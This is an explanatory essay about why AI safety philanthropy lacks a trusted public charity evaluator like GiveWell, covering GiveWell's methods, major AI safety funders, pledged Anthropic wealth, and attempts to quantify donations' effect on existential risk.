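# Choosing AI safety charities without a GiveWell: why no agreed recommendation exists and what donors can do

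## What does GiveWell do, and who pays for AI safety work?

GiveWell, an American non-profit founded in 2007, researches programmes in global health and poverty and publishes a short list of recommended charities. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, more than 35,000 donors gave in the year to January 2026. A donor who knows nothing about malaria can choose one of four charities on GiveWell's website and read in detail why GiveWell picked it.

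AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Many of its donors worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some charities do technical research, such as testing what new models can do or looking for ways to keep them under human control. Others work on policy, campaign for public and political support, or train people who want to enter the field. No list of these charities has earned trust comparable to GiveWell's.

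People who ask for "a GiveWell for AI safety" usually want both a list of recommended charities and the procedure that makes the list believable.

### From hundreds of charities to four

GiveWell's *How We Work* lists four criteria for a top charity: evidence that the programme works, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding, and transparency. GiveWell looks first at programmes, such as handing out bed nets, and then at the organisations that run them. Staff do shallow reviews of many programmes and intensive reviews of only the promising ones, according to GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities*.

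Evidence that a program works has to come from outside the charity. GiveWell reports that it has found rigorous evidence linking aid to better lives in academic studies, but never in a charity's evaluation of itself. A charity's own data can show whether it is delivering bed nets, but showing that the nets prevent deaths requires a rigorous study. Few charities meet GiveWell's standard. It reviewed 59 applications in 2007 and the websites of more than 300 charities in 2009, and its current list has four charities.

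Since August 2022, top charities have also had to meet tighter conditions. GiveWell must already have directed a significant amount of money to the programme and seen it operate at scale. The case for funding must normally rest on direct results rather than on what might be learned from a grant. GiveWell also wants a high likelihood of significant impact, which rules out programmes with a small chance of enormous impact. GiveWell says it set these conditions partly so that other people can fairly easily be confident in its recommendations, and that there may be many better giving opportunities that don't meet them.

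### What $4,000 per life saved means

GiveWell estimates the cost-effectiveness of each programme that passes the screen, meaning the good done per unit of money, from inputs it has measured or guessed. For example, it recommends Malaria Consortium, one of its four top charities, for a programme that gives children preventive medicine during the four months of the year when malaria infections are highest. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost at about $7 to protect a child and about $4,000 to save a life.

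Those two numbers differ because most of the children would have survived without treatment. Their ratio gives an estimate of one death prevented for roughly every 570 children treated.

GiveWell (2021), a methods page last updated in November 2025, explains where the $4,000 comes from. GiveWell makes a separate estimate for each funding opportunity, usually one programme in one country or region. In March 2024, for example, it granted Malaria Consortium's programme $9.9 million for Borno in Nigeria, at $6 a child and about $3,500 per life saved, and $2.0 million for Togo, at $12 a child and about $6,500 per life saved. Together, the two grants come to $11.9 million for about 3,100 lives saved, or about $3,800 per life. GiveWell takes the same kind of weighted average over all the grants it counts from 2022 to 2024, then rounds up to the nearest $500 because it doesn't think its models can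 detect differences of a few hundred dollars.

GiveWell advises donors not to take these figures literally. It uses them to find differences large enough to change a ranking, and to make its staff think through each step. The models leave out some important factors, including how well an organisation would respond to unexpected events. GiveWell compares programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that raise incomes by converting both into multiples of a common benchmark. In 2025 it generally considered only opportunities worth at least eight times that benchmark, and estimated that its grants averaged about sixteen times.

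### The next dollar

An excellent programme can still be a poor choice for the next donation. GiveWell uses the term "room for more funding" for how much more money an organisation could use well. In its hypothetical example of a mosquito net distribution, the first $1 million goes to areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. A further $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the whole $3 million is about $6,700 per life saved, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000. GiveWell has more than once withdrawn a recommendation because the charity had raised all the money it could use well.

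A donation's effect also depends on how other donors react. Suppose GiveWell plans to fill a funding gap at Helen Keller Intl, which provides vitamin A supplements, and a donor gives that charity $50 first. GiveWell can then send $50 of its own money to the next charity in line. If that charity provides bed nets, the donor has in effect paid for bed nets. GiveWell calls this "funging", from fungibility. More generally, a donation's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, including how other donors react. AI safety has one very large funder, so other donors in the field have to consider this whenever they give.

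### Publishing and revising

GiveWell publishes its models, its major assumptions and as much as it can from its conversations and site visits, and readers can put their own numbers into the calculations. A charity that won't share information has a hard time getting recommended. GiveWell keeps following the charities it recommends, publishes bad news about them along with good, and updates its impact figures every year. For some grants, it also compares the outcome with its original forecast two or three years later.

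GiveWell departs from its usual procedure when it has to. *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap* (Childs, 2026), a report for the American radio network NPR (which GiveWell helps to fund), describes one decision in 2025, after the United States dismantled its aid agency. GiveWell was considering a medical charity in northern Cameroon, and the child death rate in its spreadsheet looked implausibly high. The area was a conflict zone, so GiveWell couldn't send independent researchers to check as it normally would. A GiveWell employee tracked down the director of a hospital that the charity helped to staff. The director said that the charity's departure would be a catastrophe and that there was no real alternative. GiveWell decided that the numbers were probably close to right and approved $1.9 million.

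That evidence is weaker than the evidence for any of the top charities, and Childs presents the case as an exception. Still, the doubt was about a death rate, which someone in the area could help confirm.

### Evaluators, grantmakers and funds

People use "GiveWell" as shorthand for a charity evaluator, an organization that researches charities and publishes recommendations, with reasons, for any donor to use. A grantmaker is a person or organization that decides or recommends which projects a funder pays for, often without publishing the reasons. A fund is a pool of many donors' money that grantmakers distribute.

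GiveWell is now all three. It raised $616 million in its 2025 financial year, about 95% of it not earmarked for a particular charity, and directed $427 million to charities. For the first time, most of the money it directed (71%) went to programmes outside its top four charities. GiveWell attributes that shift to the top charities' funding needs that year and says its opinion of them hasn't changed. In November 2026, GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* recommended that donors give to the All Grants Fund, which can pay for pilots, research and other less proven work. GiveWell expected to make more than $1 billion of grants in 2026.

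Most of GiveWell's donors now let it choose where their money goes, rather than picking charities from its list themselves. They presumably trust it to choose because it had already published that list and years of reasoning. No AI safety funder has an equivalent public record.

### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011, and Open Philanthropy was started to give away its money. Under its new name, it also advises other donors and runs funds they can join, and it seeks people who want to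 give more than $250,000 a year. It has little to offer smaller donors. GiveWell notes that Open Philanthropy had no official recommendations for individual donors.

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (posted as lukeprog, 2026) that the organization expected to move about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders it advises. The figure is a projection from a post written in May to attract job applicants, not a total of grants made.

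In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from $175 million, which it called a one-off surge. If both plans hold, Coefficient Giving will put about $1 billion into GiveWell's recommendations and about the same amount into AI in a single year. A shortage of total funding therefore can't explain why global health has a trusted public list and AI safety doesn't.

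The other funders are much smaller. Julian Hazell worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years and then left for one of them, Astralis. Writing as JulianHazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, he describes most of the field's main funders:

- Longview Philanthropy runs its own AI programme and advises major donors on AI safety.
- The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications all year round across longtermist causes, AI safety among them. (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.)
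- Macroscopic Ventures makes both grants and investments in AI safety and related areas.
- Astralis Foundation is newer and smaller than Coefficient Giving, and growing.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in part-time grantmakers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been one of them, says in a comment under Muehlhauser's post that they investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, has been a recommender three times; writing as thezvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he calls the process highly time constrained.

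Hazell guesses that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles raises the total to perhaps 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each directs about $17 million to $33 million on average. Muehlhauser expects a new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Both think there are too few grantmakers, but others in the field disagree.

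One training programme is an example of what such a person can help start. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by some Stanford students, a summer course to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Hazell quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive as saying that the course became MATS, which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but that figure doesn't show how many of them would have entered the field anyway. Hazell adds that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and advises anyone who needs more proof to ask grantmakers in private.

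Hazell's estimate of thirty to sixty people is small for a field with a billion dollars a year to spend, though perhaps not for a charity evaluator. GiveWell says that more than 70,000 hours of research a year go into its recommendations. At 1,800 hours per person, that is about 39 full-time researchers, which is within Hazell's range. The figure dates from September 2025 and is probably higher now, since GiveWell has been hiring fast. The comparison is crude because grantmakers also recruit founders, advise grantees and seek out other funders; Hazell guesses that a third of his own time went on things other than making grants. But it does suggest that the number of people already employed to vet AI safety charities is not drastically below GiveWell's. Small donors, however, lack access to their conclusions. Hazell describes the work as largely behind the scenes, with no public product, and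 Muehlhauser counts access to private information about grantees among Coefficient Giving's advantages.

### The Anthropic money

A second source of money may soon exceed everything above. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Associated Press, in a story carried by KSL, reported a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Early in 2026, when private investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer had estimated the same pledges at roughly $38 billion.

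Many employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches with shares of its own. Anthropic has also put 5% of its stock into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns outright. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reviewed the filings for Fortune after the third day of trading, when the shares closed at $87.64, a little above the offer price of $83. The table values all three sources of money at that closing price. The values for employees and founders are converted from her figures, which used $95 and $83 a share.

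| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | When money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | about $74 billion | no timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company match | about $70 billion | mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | about $118 billion | up to a year after the offering for most of their shares |

The largest sum in the table is also the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have no legal force. The Associated Press reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, the shares may sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors take the tax deduction now and choose recipients later. Canelakes points out that the law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum amount each year.

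None of this money is reserved for AI safety. The charities that spoke to the Associated Press about their hopes for it work on cash transfers to poor households and research into wild animal welfare. According to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one co-founder is about to give to a government savings scheme for children. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the labour market as its example of what the Public Benefit Fund might address, and mentions large gifts to traditional non-profits or payments to particular groups of people. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which would exclude some of the advocacy that AI safety groups do.

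However, even a small fraction of this money would matter to such a small field. One per cent of the roughly $262 billion in the table is $2.6 billion, more than twice what Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to provide for AI grants in 2026. It would presumably arrive over many years, and a fall in the share price would shrink it. The founders have not yet decided how much to give, when, or to whom.

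## Why does GiveWell's method not carry over?

In July 2010, a reader wrote on GiveWell's blog that its standard methodology couldn't handle "friendly AI", an early name for advanced AI that stays safe for humans. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, agreed and said the methodology was still a work in progress. He later led Open Philanthropy and started its AI programme.

The question has since come up at least twice on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In a July 2023 thread, a user asked "Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?" In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a given group would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Several of the reasons people gave concern the evidence,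 and some are much stronger than others.

### Nobody sees the result in time

In the 2023 thread, a commenter called CEvans argued that donors can't observe the outcome they care about in time to learn from it. Campos and Schiff make the same argument more fully in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Extinction happens at most once, and nobody could use it to improve the next round of grants. If extinction never happens, it will be hard to tell whether any charity helped prevent it. Environmental charities can count wildlife or measure water quality and carbon emissions, but existential risk has no equivalent measure.

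Jeff Kaufman replied in the thread that projects have earlier steps that people can measure. Policy work is a good test of this, since many people think it is too hard to measure. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, gives some examples in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*. Bills sometimes contain language taken from a charity's publications, and a donor can call congressional staff to ask how influential a campaign was. Lewars wants charities to write down their targets before the money arrives, put a probability on each, and score them once a year. One climate group he worked with gave a bipartisan permitting bill a 65% chance of passing in the current Congress. It gave a bill on emissions intensity a 20% chance in the House and 30% in the Senate.

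Lewars sells this kind of advice, so he has a reason to recommend it. But he also describes what can happen without it. A grantee said it had succeeded because it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, it said that only 20% had taken even partial effect.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a 2026 post by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, applies a similar idea to many projects at once. For each of 18 AI safety proposals seeking money at the end of July 2026, the company's AI forecaster estimated the chance that an outside actor would take a costly public action that relied on the project's work by the end of 2028. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the action was a sitting parliamentarian signing a public statement. For Transluce, it was a leading AI company or a government institute documenting its use of Transluce's tools in an official test of a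 model. The forecaster repeated each estimate for no donation, a partial donation and the full request, to isolate what the money would change. For one journalism project, the chance was 78% with no donation, 79% with $50,000 and 81% with $171,000.

CEvans replied to Kaufman that people still have to guess how such steps affect the risk. I think the comparison with global health fails here. A bed net charity only has to show that it delivered the nets, because outside studies have linked nets to fewer deaths. An AI safety charity can also show that it delivered something, such as a clause in a law or a testing tool that companies use, but no outside study shows how much these lower the chance of a catastrophe. Campos and Schiff add that funders often choose indicators based on strategic views about what lowers risk. A good score on such an indicator can't show that the view behind it is right.

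Kaufman's reply still supports a more modest evaluator that tells donors which charities do what they said they would. Donors seem to lack even that. Lewars cites the Berlin think tank Future Matters, which found that 13 of 22 major donors who took well-paid jobs in order to give couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies.

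Some people think the demand for measurement is the mistake. *Why GiveWell can't recommend MIRI or anything like it* defends the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI. It likens GiveWell to the man in the old joke who looks for his wallet under a street lamp because the light is better there. At the time, GiveWell recommended seven charities, six in health and one that gave money to poor people. The criticism has some merit, but a donor who gives up on measurement still needs a way to choose between MIRI and dozens of other groups.

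### The field changes faster than a study can run

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, raised the problem of speed in Trazzi's thread. As she understood it, one 2016 health study of the kind GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. ChatGPT was less than three years old when she wrote. If an eight-year study of an AI safety programme had begun in 2017, when the technology behind ChatGPT was a new idea, the field would have changed greatly by the time the study ended.

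Zabel gave two examples of how quickly an estimate can become outdated. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of an AI model compute, can come into and go out of fashion within a few years. A charity that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election.

The obvious response is to do quicker studies and repeat them. In a landscape report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work, identified 77 organisations, and called for repeated fast, rigorous scans of the field. GiveWell also revises its figures every year, so a recommendation doesn't have to be permanent.

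GiveWell can revise quickly because the slow work of measuring an intervention's effect is already finished. The effect of a bed net on malaria doesn't change much from one year to the next, so GiveWell mostly needs new data on costs, places and death rates. A fast scan of AI safety has no such evidence to build on. Donors can learn from it who works on what, where the money is and which areas look neglected, but little about which programmes work, because nobody has had time to find out.

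In the same thread, Austin Chen of Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, compared AI safety to early-stage venture funding, where investors bet on unproven teams and ideas. GiveWell's work is closer to analysing shares in public companies, which come with years of data. If so, an evaluator might do better to judge people, whose abilities may change more slowly than research fashions. But such judgements are harder to publish and harder for readers to check.

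### Two donors can read the same facts and disagree

Rankings of AI safety charities depend heavily on a donor's worldview, meaning their assumptions about when powerful AI will arrive, what the main threats are, which remedies could work and what matters morally.

Suppose two donors are choosing between PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and the training programme MATS. They agree on some invented numbers. A grant to PauseAI US does ten units of good if governments are willing to agree to a pause, and none if they aren't. The same grant to MATS does three units either way. A donor who thinks there is a 50% chance that governments are willing expects five units from PauseAI US and gives to it. A donor who puts the chance at 10% expects one unit from PauseAI US and gives to MATS instead. The two grants are equally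 good at 30%. An evaluator could check both charities' accounts and confirm every claim about protests and trainees without changing either donor's choice, because the donors disagree only about how likely governments are to be willing.

Real donors and campaigners disagree at least this much. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations to PauseAI, holds that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a pause. On that view, MATS is training people for work that can't yet succeed. Campos and Schiff describe another camp that wants to keep developing large language models until the models can do safety research themselves. A pause could delay the tool this camp expects to solve the problem.

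People disagree about whether a pause is feasible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. The project thinks China might plausibly agree, partly because it is behind in the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two countries would not have to trust each other, because they would jointly control the supply of new chips and both know where all the existing ones are. A donor who finds this convincing has more reason to fund PauseAI US, and one who thinks either government would cheat has less.

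The same disagreement affects rankings within technical research. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans for keeping AI under human control by how much political will they need. There might be ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, one to three years if only the US government acts, and two to nine months if a leading company has to rely on its own head start. A five-year research programme is a good use of money in the first case but nearly worthless in the last.

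Donors can't always explain their own position. Michael Dickens, who wrote the Rethink Priorities report, explains his personal choices in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). He calls campaigning for a pause the "least-bad plan", although he doesn't expect it to work. He admits that he has no strong argument that the alternatives are worse, and that it just seems true to him. It's hard to see what an evaluator could publish that would persuade a donor with the opposite hunch.

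The different worldviews do share some common ground, though. Dickens expects moderate regulation to fail, yet he supports protecting whistleblowers and monitoring the computing power that AI uses. Both policies could help moderate regulation succeed and make a later halt easier. An evaluator could look for charities that do well under several worldviews, but it is unclear how many would qualify, and a charity that everyone finds acceptable may not be anyone's first choice.

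### The work may do harm

A bed net charity that performs badly mostly wastes money, but an AI safety charity can perform well and still make a catastrophe more likely, for example by helping AI companies build powerful systems sooner.

Campos and Schiff cite Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation with a central role in the field, which closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm. The staff had these doubts even though they knew far more about the programme than any outside evaluator could have learned.

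The other case is a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant had little effect on the pace of AI, and that it may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's safety work. Both sides agree that OpenAI became very successful, but they disagree about what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

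Better monitoring can't settle whether slowing AI down is good. If it's a mistake, a campaign that hits all its targets does more damage than one that misses them. Lewars concedes that no monitoring plan will resolve reasonable disagreement on this question, and that donors who fund this work have to accept the risk.

Dickens thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. He therefore favours groups that say loudly and credibly that the risk from misaligned AI is their priority. This may screen out some groups that would drift towards building AI. But it only tests a group's intentions, so it doesn't address Lightcone's doubts, which were about effects.

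The possibility of harm arguably makes independent evaluation more valuable, because a donor who skips the research can be fairly confident of doing no damage with a malaria charity but not with an AI safety charity. *GiveWell for AI safety*, a post from Manifund's circle, lists long feedback loops and high downside risks among the obstacles, but still proposes ways to help donors. An evaluator could at least publish the strongest case that each charity does harm. That case would be weaker for some charities than for others, since the worry about speeding up AI applies more to a laboratory than to a group that lobbies for whistleblower protection.

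### Comparisons with malaria charities need moral philosophy

Trazzi also asked for comparisons with the charities that GiveWell recommends. Zabel replied that these depend on hard questions in population ethics, which deals with how much the existence and welfare of future people matter. An estimate would also require guessing how many beings with moral standing the far future might contain. In 2010, a commenter on GiveWell's blog made a related point. He suggested that, for people who want to maximise total welfare, even the best charity for people alive today could hardly match one that slightly reduced existential risk. Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist has much less reason to agree.

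This is the weakest of the five objections. A donor who has already decided to give to AI safety doesn't need the comparison, and one who hasn't can choose to count only people alive today, since extinction in the next few decades would kill them too. They would still have to guess how much a donation lowers the risk, but they wouldn't have to decide how to value future generations.

Donors' values still affect choices within AI safety. Dickens considers charities that try to make advanced AI good for animals as well as humans. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI which serves human interests would also be good for animals. There is then a 20% chance of a bad outcome for animals, yet this work gets much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. Dickens took this argument for funding the work seriously enough to reconsider his priorities, though he still chose to fund work against existential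 risk. A donor who gives no moral weight to animals could ignore this argument.

### Where the new money changes the answer

Even with good evidence, an evaluator is only worth paying for if enough donors will use its work. In Trazzi's 2025 thread, Zabel thought AI safety probably had far fewer small and medium-sized donors who would respond to published estimates than GiveWell did.

That may change once Anthropic employees can give away their pledged shares. Lewars expects many large donors with little or no experience of making grants. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), people who suddenly become rich enough to be philanthropists often either retreat into work and let the chance to give pass, or give to the first credible organisation with a compelling pitch. A trusted public list would help both groups.

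Unlike GiveWell's typical donor, many of the new donors can get private advice. Longview Philanthropy offers it to people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, and Coefficient Giving also advises large donors. The case for a public list is therefore strongest if there are more new donors than these advisers can handle, or if some donors want a second opinion they can check.

An evaluator also needs charities that can use more money. At the end of 2025, Dickens thought that every tax-deductible group on his shortlist deserved more. One or two large new donors could fill those funding gaps within months, making a published recommendation out of date. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that if very large funders will soon be able to expand existing organisations massively, today's donors should concentrate on starting new ones. More money would make advice more valuable, but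 if that argument is right, the most useful donations will go to groups with no record for an evaluator to examine.

GiveWell can also count on findings that last for years and donors who broadly agree on what counts as success, and I don't see how the money helps with either. It can pay for more frequent scans, but it can't stop the field from changing. It may also widen the disagreement among donors. Campos and Schiff report that people in AI safety are split over whether companies such as Anthropic do more good than harm, and many of the new donors will have earned their money there. They would presumably be slow to trust a list with campaigns against their employer at the top.

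### Recommendations with conditions attached

One commenter in Trazzi's thread thought any estimate that ignored these basic disagreements was doomed, but saw some promise in estimates conditional on a worldview. An evaluator would state a worldview and estimate what an extra million dollars would do for a given kind of work if that worldview were correct. It could group similar worldviews that are common and publish a separate list for each group.

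Dickens's post already works roughly this way. He says he wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, explains why, and then judges organisations by whether they help bring that about. Because he states his goal first, readers can decide whether they share it before relying on his conclusions.

This would largely deal with the problem of the two donors and help with disputes about harm that come from different worldviews. But just four yes-or-no questions produce sixteen possible lists, for example whether powerful AI is close, whether a pause is feasible, whether technical research can succeed in time and whether animals matter. Many donors also don't know which list fits their views, and newcomers may want advice on those questions most of all. Within each list, the evaluator would still have to guess how much a law or a research paper lowers the risk.

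Another proposal is to compare only charities that do similar work. Chen and Abramovitch tried this with video channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), as early work towards a "GiveWell for AI safety". They multiplied each channel's viewing minutes by three quality scores and divided by the cost. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 unadjusted minutes for paying YouTube to promote an existing video.

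Even this ranking depends partly on the donor's worldview. One of the three scores measures how well a video's message matches the donor's values, on a scale from 1 down to -1. A video that calls for a pause might get 1 from a supporter of PauseAI and a negative score from someone who thinks a pause would be a disaster. The choice of unit also matters. A video by Siliconversations, a channel the ranking left out, had at most 80,000 views but led viewers to send more than 2,000 emails to politicians. A donor who cares more about action than viewing time might rank that channel first.

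People can at least check the inputs. Trazzi, a video maker who appeared in the ranking, replied that Chen and Abramovitch had the figures for his short videos badly wrong. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389 adjusted minutes per dollar. He has an interest in the result, but a third party can look up views and costs. An error that large in a guess about extinction risk could go unnoticed for years.

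Chen and Abramovitch chose YouTube because the data was easiest to get there. Donors can't use their ranking to decide whether to fund videos rather than research or lobbying, though the two hope to compare those later. For now, any donor can copy the spreadsheet and enter their own scores, which combines the two proposals on a small scale. With up-to-date figures, it could be useful to someone who has already decided to fund videos and knows what the videos should argue for.

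## Can a donation's effect on AI risk be put in numbers?

A few people have tried to estimate how much a project lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. Their unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in that probability. A project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% averts 100 microdooms.

*Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023) drew two worked examples from Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. Larsen thought donors could do better than simply trust grantmakers' judgement. He wanted numbers because a charity's champions can reason well and still be wrong about how much good it does. He said he would love to fund someone who could produce good ones.

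### A law and a year of research

Larsen's first example is a project to pass a law regulating the training of the most advanced AI models. He puts the chance that the law passes at 4%, after considering how often laws pass and how favourable the political climate is. He guesses the law would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Multiplying the two gives 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

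Larsen's other example is one year of research by an average participant in the training programme MATS. He estimates that about 100 people had worked on AI alignment for ten years, or 1,000 person-years, but this seems low to him, so he triples it to 3,000. He supposes that this work has solved 1% of the alignment problem, by which he means knowing how to build a superintelligent AI that pursues what humanity would want on reflection. He also supposes that solving the whole problem is "50% of what is necessary for an existential win". One year of research is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms.

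On these figures, the law project does as much good as 240 years of research. Larsen gives no costs, so a donor would have to supply them. If a year of research costs $100,000 (an invented figure), the law project is the better buy as long as it costs less than $24 million.

Larsen calls both estimates terrible. His formula leaves out what a trainee learns for later and the other people the trainee's research draws into the field, though either may account for most of the research's value. The law might make it harder to pass a better one. He still thinks the estimates are better than nothing, and that ten hours of work on each would make them much less uncertain.

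Some of the problems are easy to fix once they are visible. For example, 4% is the chance that the law passes, but a donor needs to know how much the project adds to that chance. If the law would have had a 3% chance without the project, the project is worth 100 microdooms instead of 400.

Larsen also warns that multiplying single guesses instead of ranges introduces error. This matters most when the guesses are related, as they probably are here, because a strict law is harder to pass than a weak one. Suppose the project is equally likely to push either of two bills. The strict bill has a 1% chance of passing and would cut the risk by two points. The weak bill has a 7% chance and would not cut the risk at all. The average chance of passing is still 4% and the average benefit is still one point, but the project is now worth only 100 microdooms, because the bill more likely to pass would have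 no effect on the risk.

### "50% of what is necessary"

CEvans, the commenter who doubted that donors could ever see results in time, agreed that rough numbers are better than none but didn't expect ten hours of work to improve them much. CEvans also argued that some of the inputs have no clear meaning. For example, saying that solving alignment is "50% of what is necessary" could mean that it would halve the risk from AI this century, that it would raise the chance of lasting safety by 50%, or that it makes up half the total work.

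The choice between these makes a large difference. Larsen's arithmetic works if a full solution lowers the risk by 50 percentage points, which requires a starting estimate of at least 50%. If a donor puts the risk at 10% and takes the phrase to mean that a solution would halve it, the reduction is five percentage points. The same year of research is worth about 0.17 microdooms, a tenth of Larsen's figure.

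CEvans guessed that Larsen meant half of the work. In that case the formula probably has the wrong form, because the value of solving alignment depends on how much of the other half gets done. If a solution protects nobody until governments require companies to use it, research might be worth nothing without that requirement and a great deal with it. The formula also assigns the same value to every 1% of the problem solved, but nobody knows whether a partial solution would prevent most of the danger or none of it.

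CEvans thinks this makes a final figure misleading to donors who don't know the field well. I think that's right, but the exchange also counts in Larsen's favour. CEvans could find the weak step because Larsen had written it down. A grantmaker who only says that alignment research looks promising may be relying on the same step without anyone noticing.

### How a good project becomes a harmful one

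Larsen mentions in passing that the law could create a licensing body that the industry then takes over, making the effect minus five points instead of plus one. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, so the probability in the following illustration is invented.

Suppose the law, if it passes, has an 80% chance of working as intended and lowering the risk by one percentage point, and a 20% chance of backfiring and raising it by five. The expected value is then 0.04 × (0.8 × 1% − 0.2 × 5%), which is minus 80 microdooms. A project that looked 240 times as good as a year of research would do harm on average. If the chance of backfiring were 10%, the expected value would be plus 160 microdooms.

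Errors in the other inputs change the estimate of how much good the law would do, but they can't turn a good law into a bad one. If Larsen is wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of passing, the law is worth 40 microdooms or 4,000, and a donor may still want to fund it. People can research that chance by looking at past bills and talking to congressional staff. They have much less evidence about the chance of backfiring, which determines whether a donor should give at all.

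### Counting years of research

An evaluator can measure something closer to the charity's own work and leave the reader to estimate the effect on risk, which is the hardest step. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, is an early example. The center commissioned a set of models to help it choose between programmes that bring people into AI safety research.

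Their unit, the quality-adjusted research year, is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, working now and at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. A year on a less relevant topic, or a year of a student's work, counts for less than one unit. A programme's benefit is the expected number of units with the programme minus the expected number without it.

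The estimates vary by a factor of thousands. Atlas, a fellowship for young people, is estimated to produce 4.7 years of research per $1 million, and a student group 140. The estimate is 3,300 for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and 29,000 for a social event at the same conference. The social event cost $5,200 and supposedly led to 150 extra years of research, or about $35 per year of research. That seems implausibly low. The figure presumably depends on a guess about how many guests changed what they work on, and for how long.

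The comparison between students and professionals depends on when the research happens. In the models, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, because early researchers can do more to shape a small field. At that rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might be finishing a doctorate. Others think the most useful safety work will require studying more advanced AI systems. For someone who values research 20% more for each year of delay, a year of research today is worth less than a quarter of a year of research done eight years from now. The value of that future research, relative to research today, differs by a factor of about 26 between the two views.

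The Center for AI Safety meant the models to support its decisions without determining them, and said that a programme with a low score could still deserve a place in a portfolio. It also published the code, which let readers question how the models worked. One reader of a companion piece, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, looked for a tenfold difference in researchers' output that the discussion had mentioned, and found every ability setting equal to one. The models adjust separately for ability and for the type of researcher, which may explain the discrepancy.

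These figures are three years old, and the unit only suits programmes that produce research. Work by politicians and lobbyists is valued at zero. A donor choosing between MATS and PauseAI US would therefore get an estimate for MATS but a zero for PauseAI US, whatever its campaign achieved.

### Counting minutes of attention

Chen and Abramovitch's ranking of video channels also does not measure the channels' effect on AI risk. They estimated minutes watched from the creators' data where they could get it, and otherwise assumed that viewers watch a third of each video.

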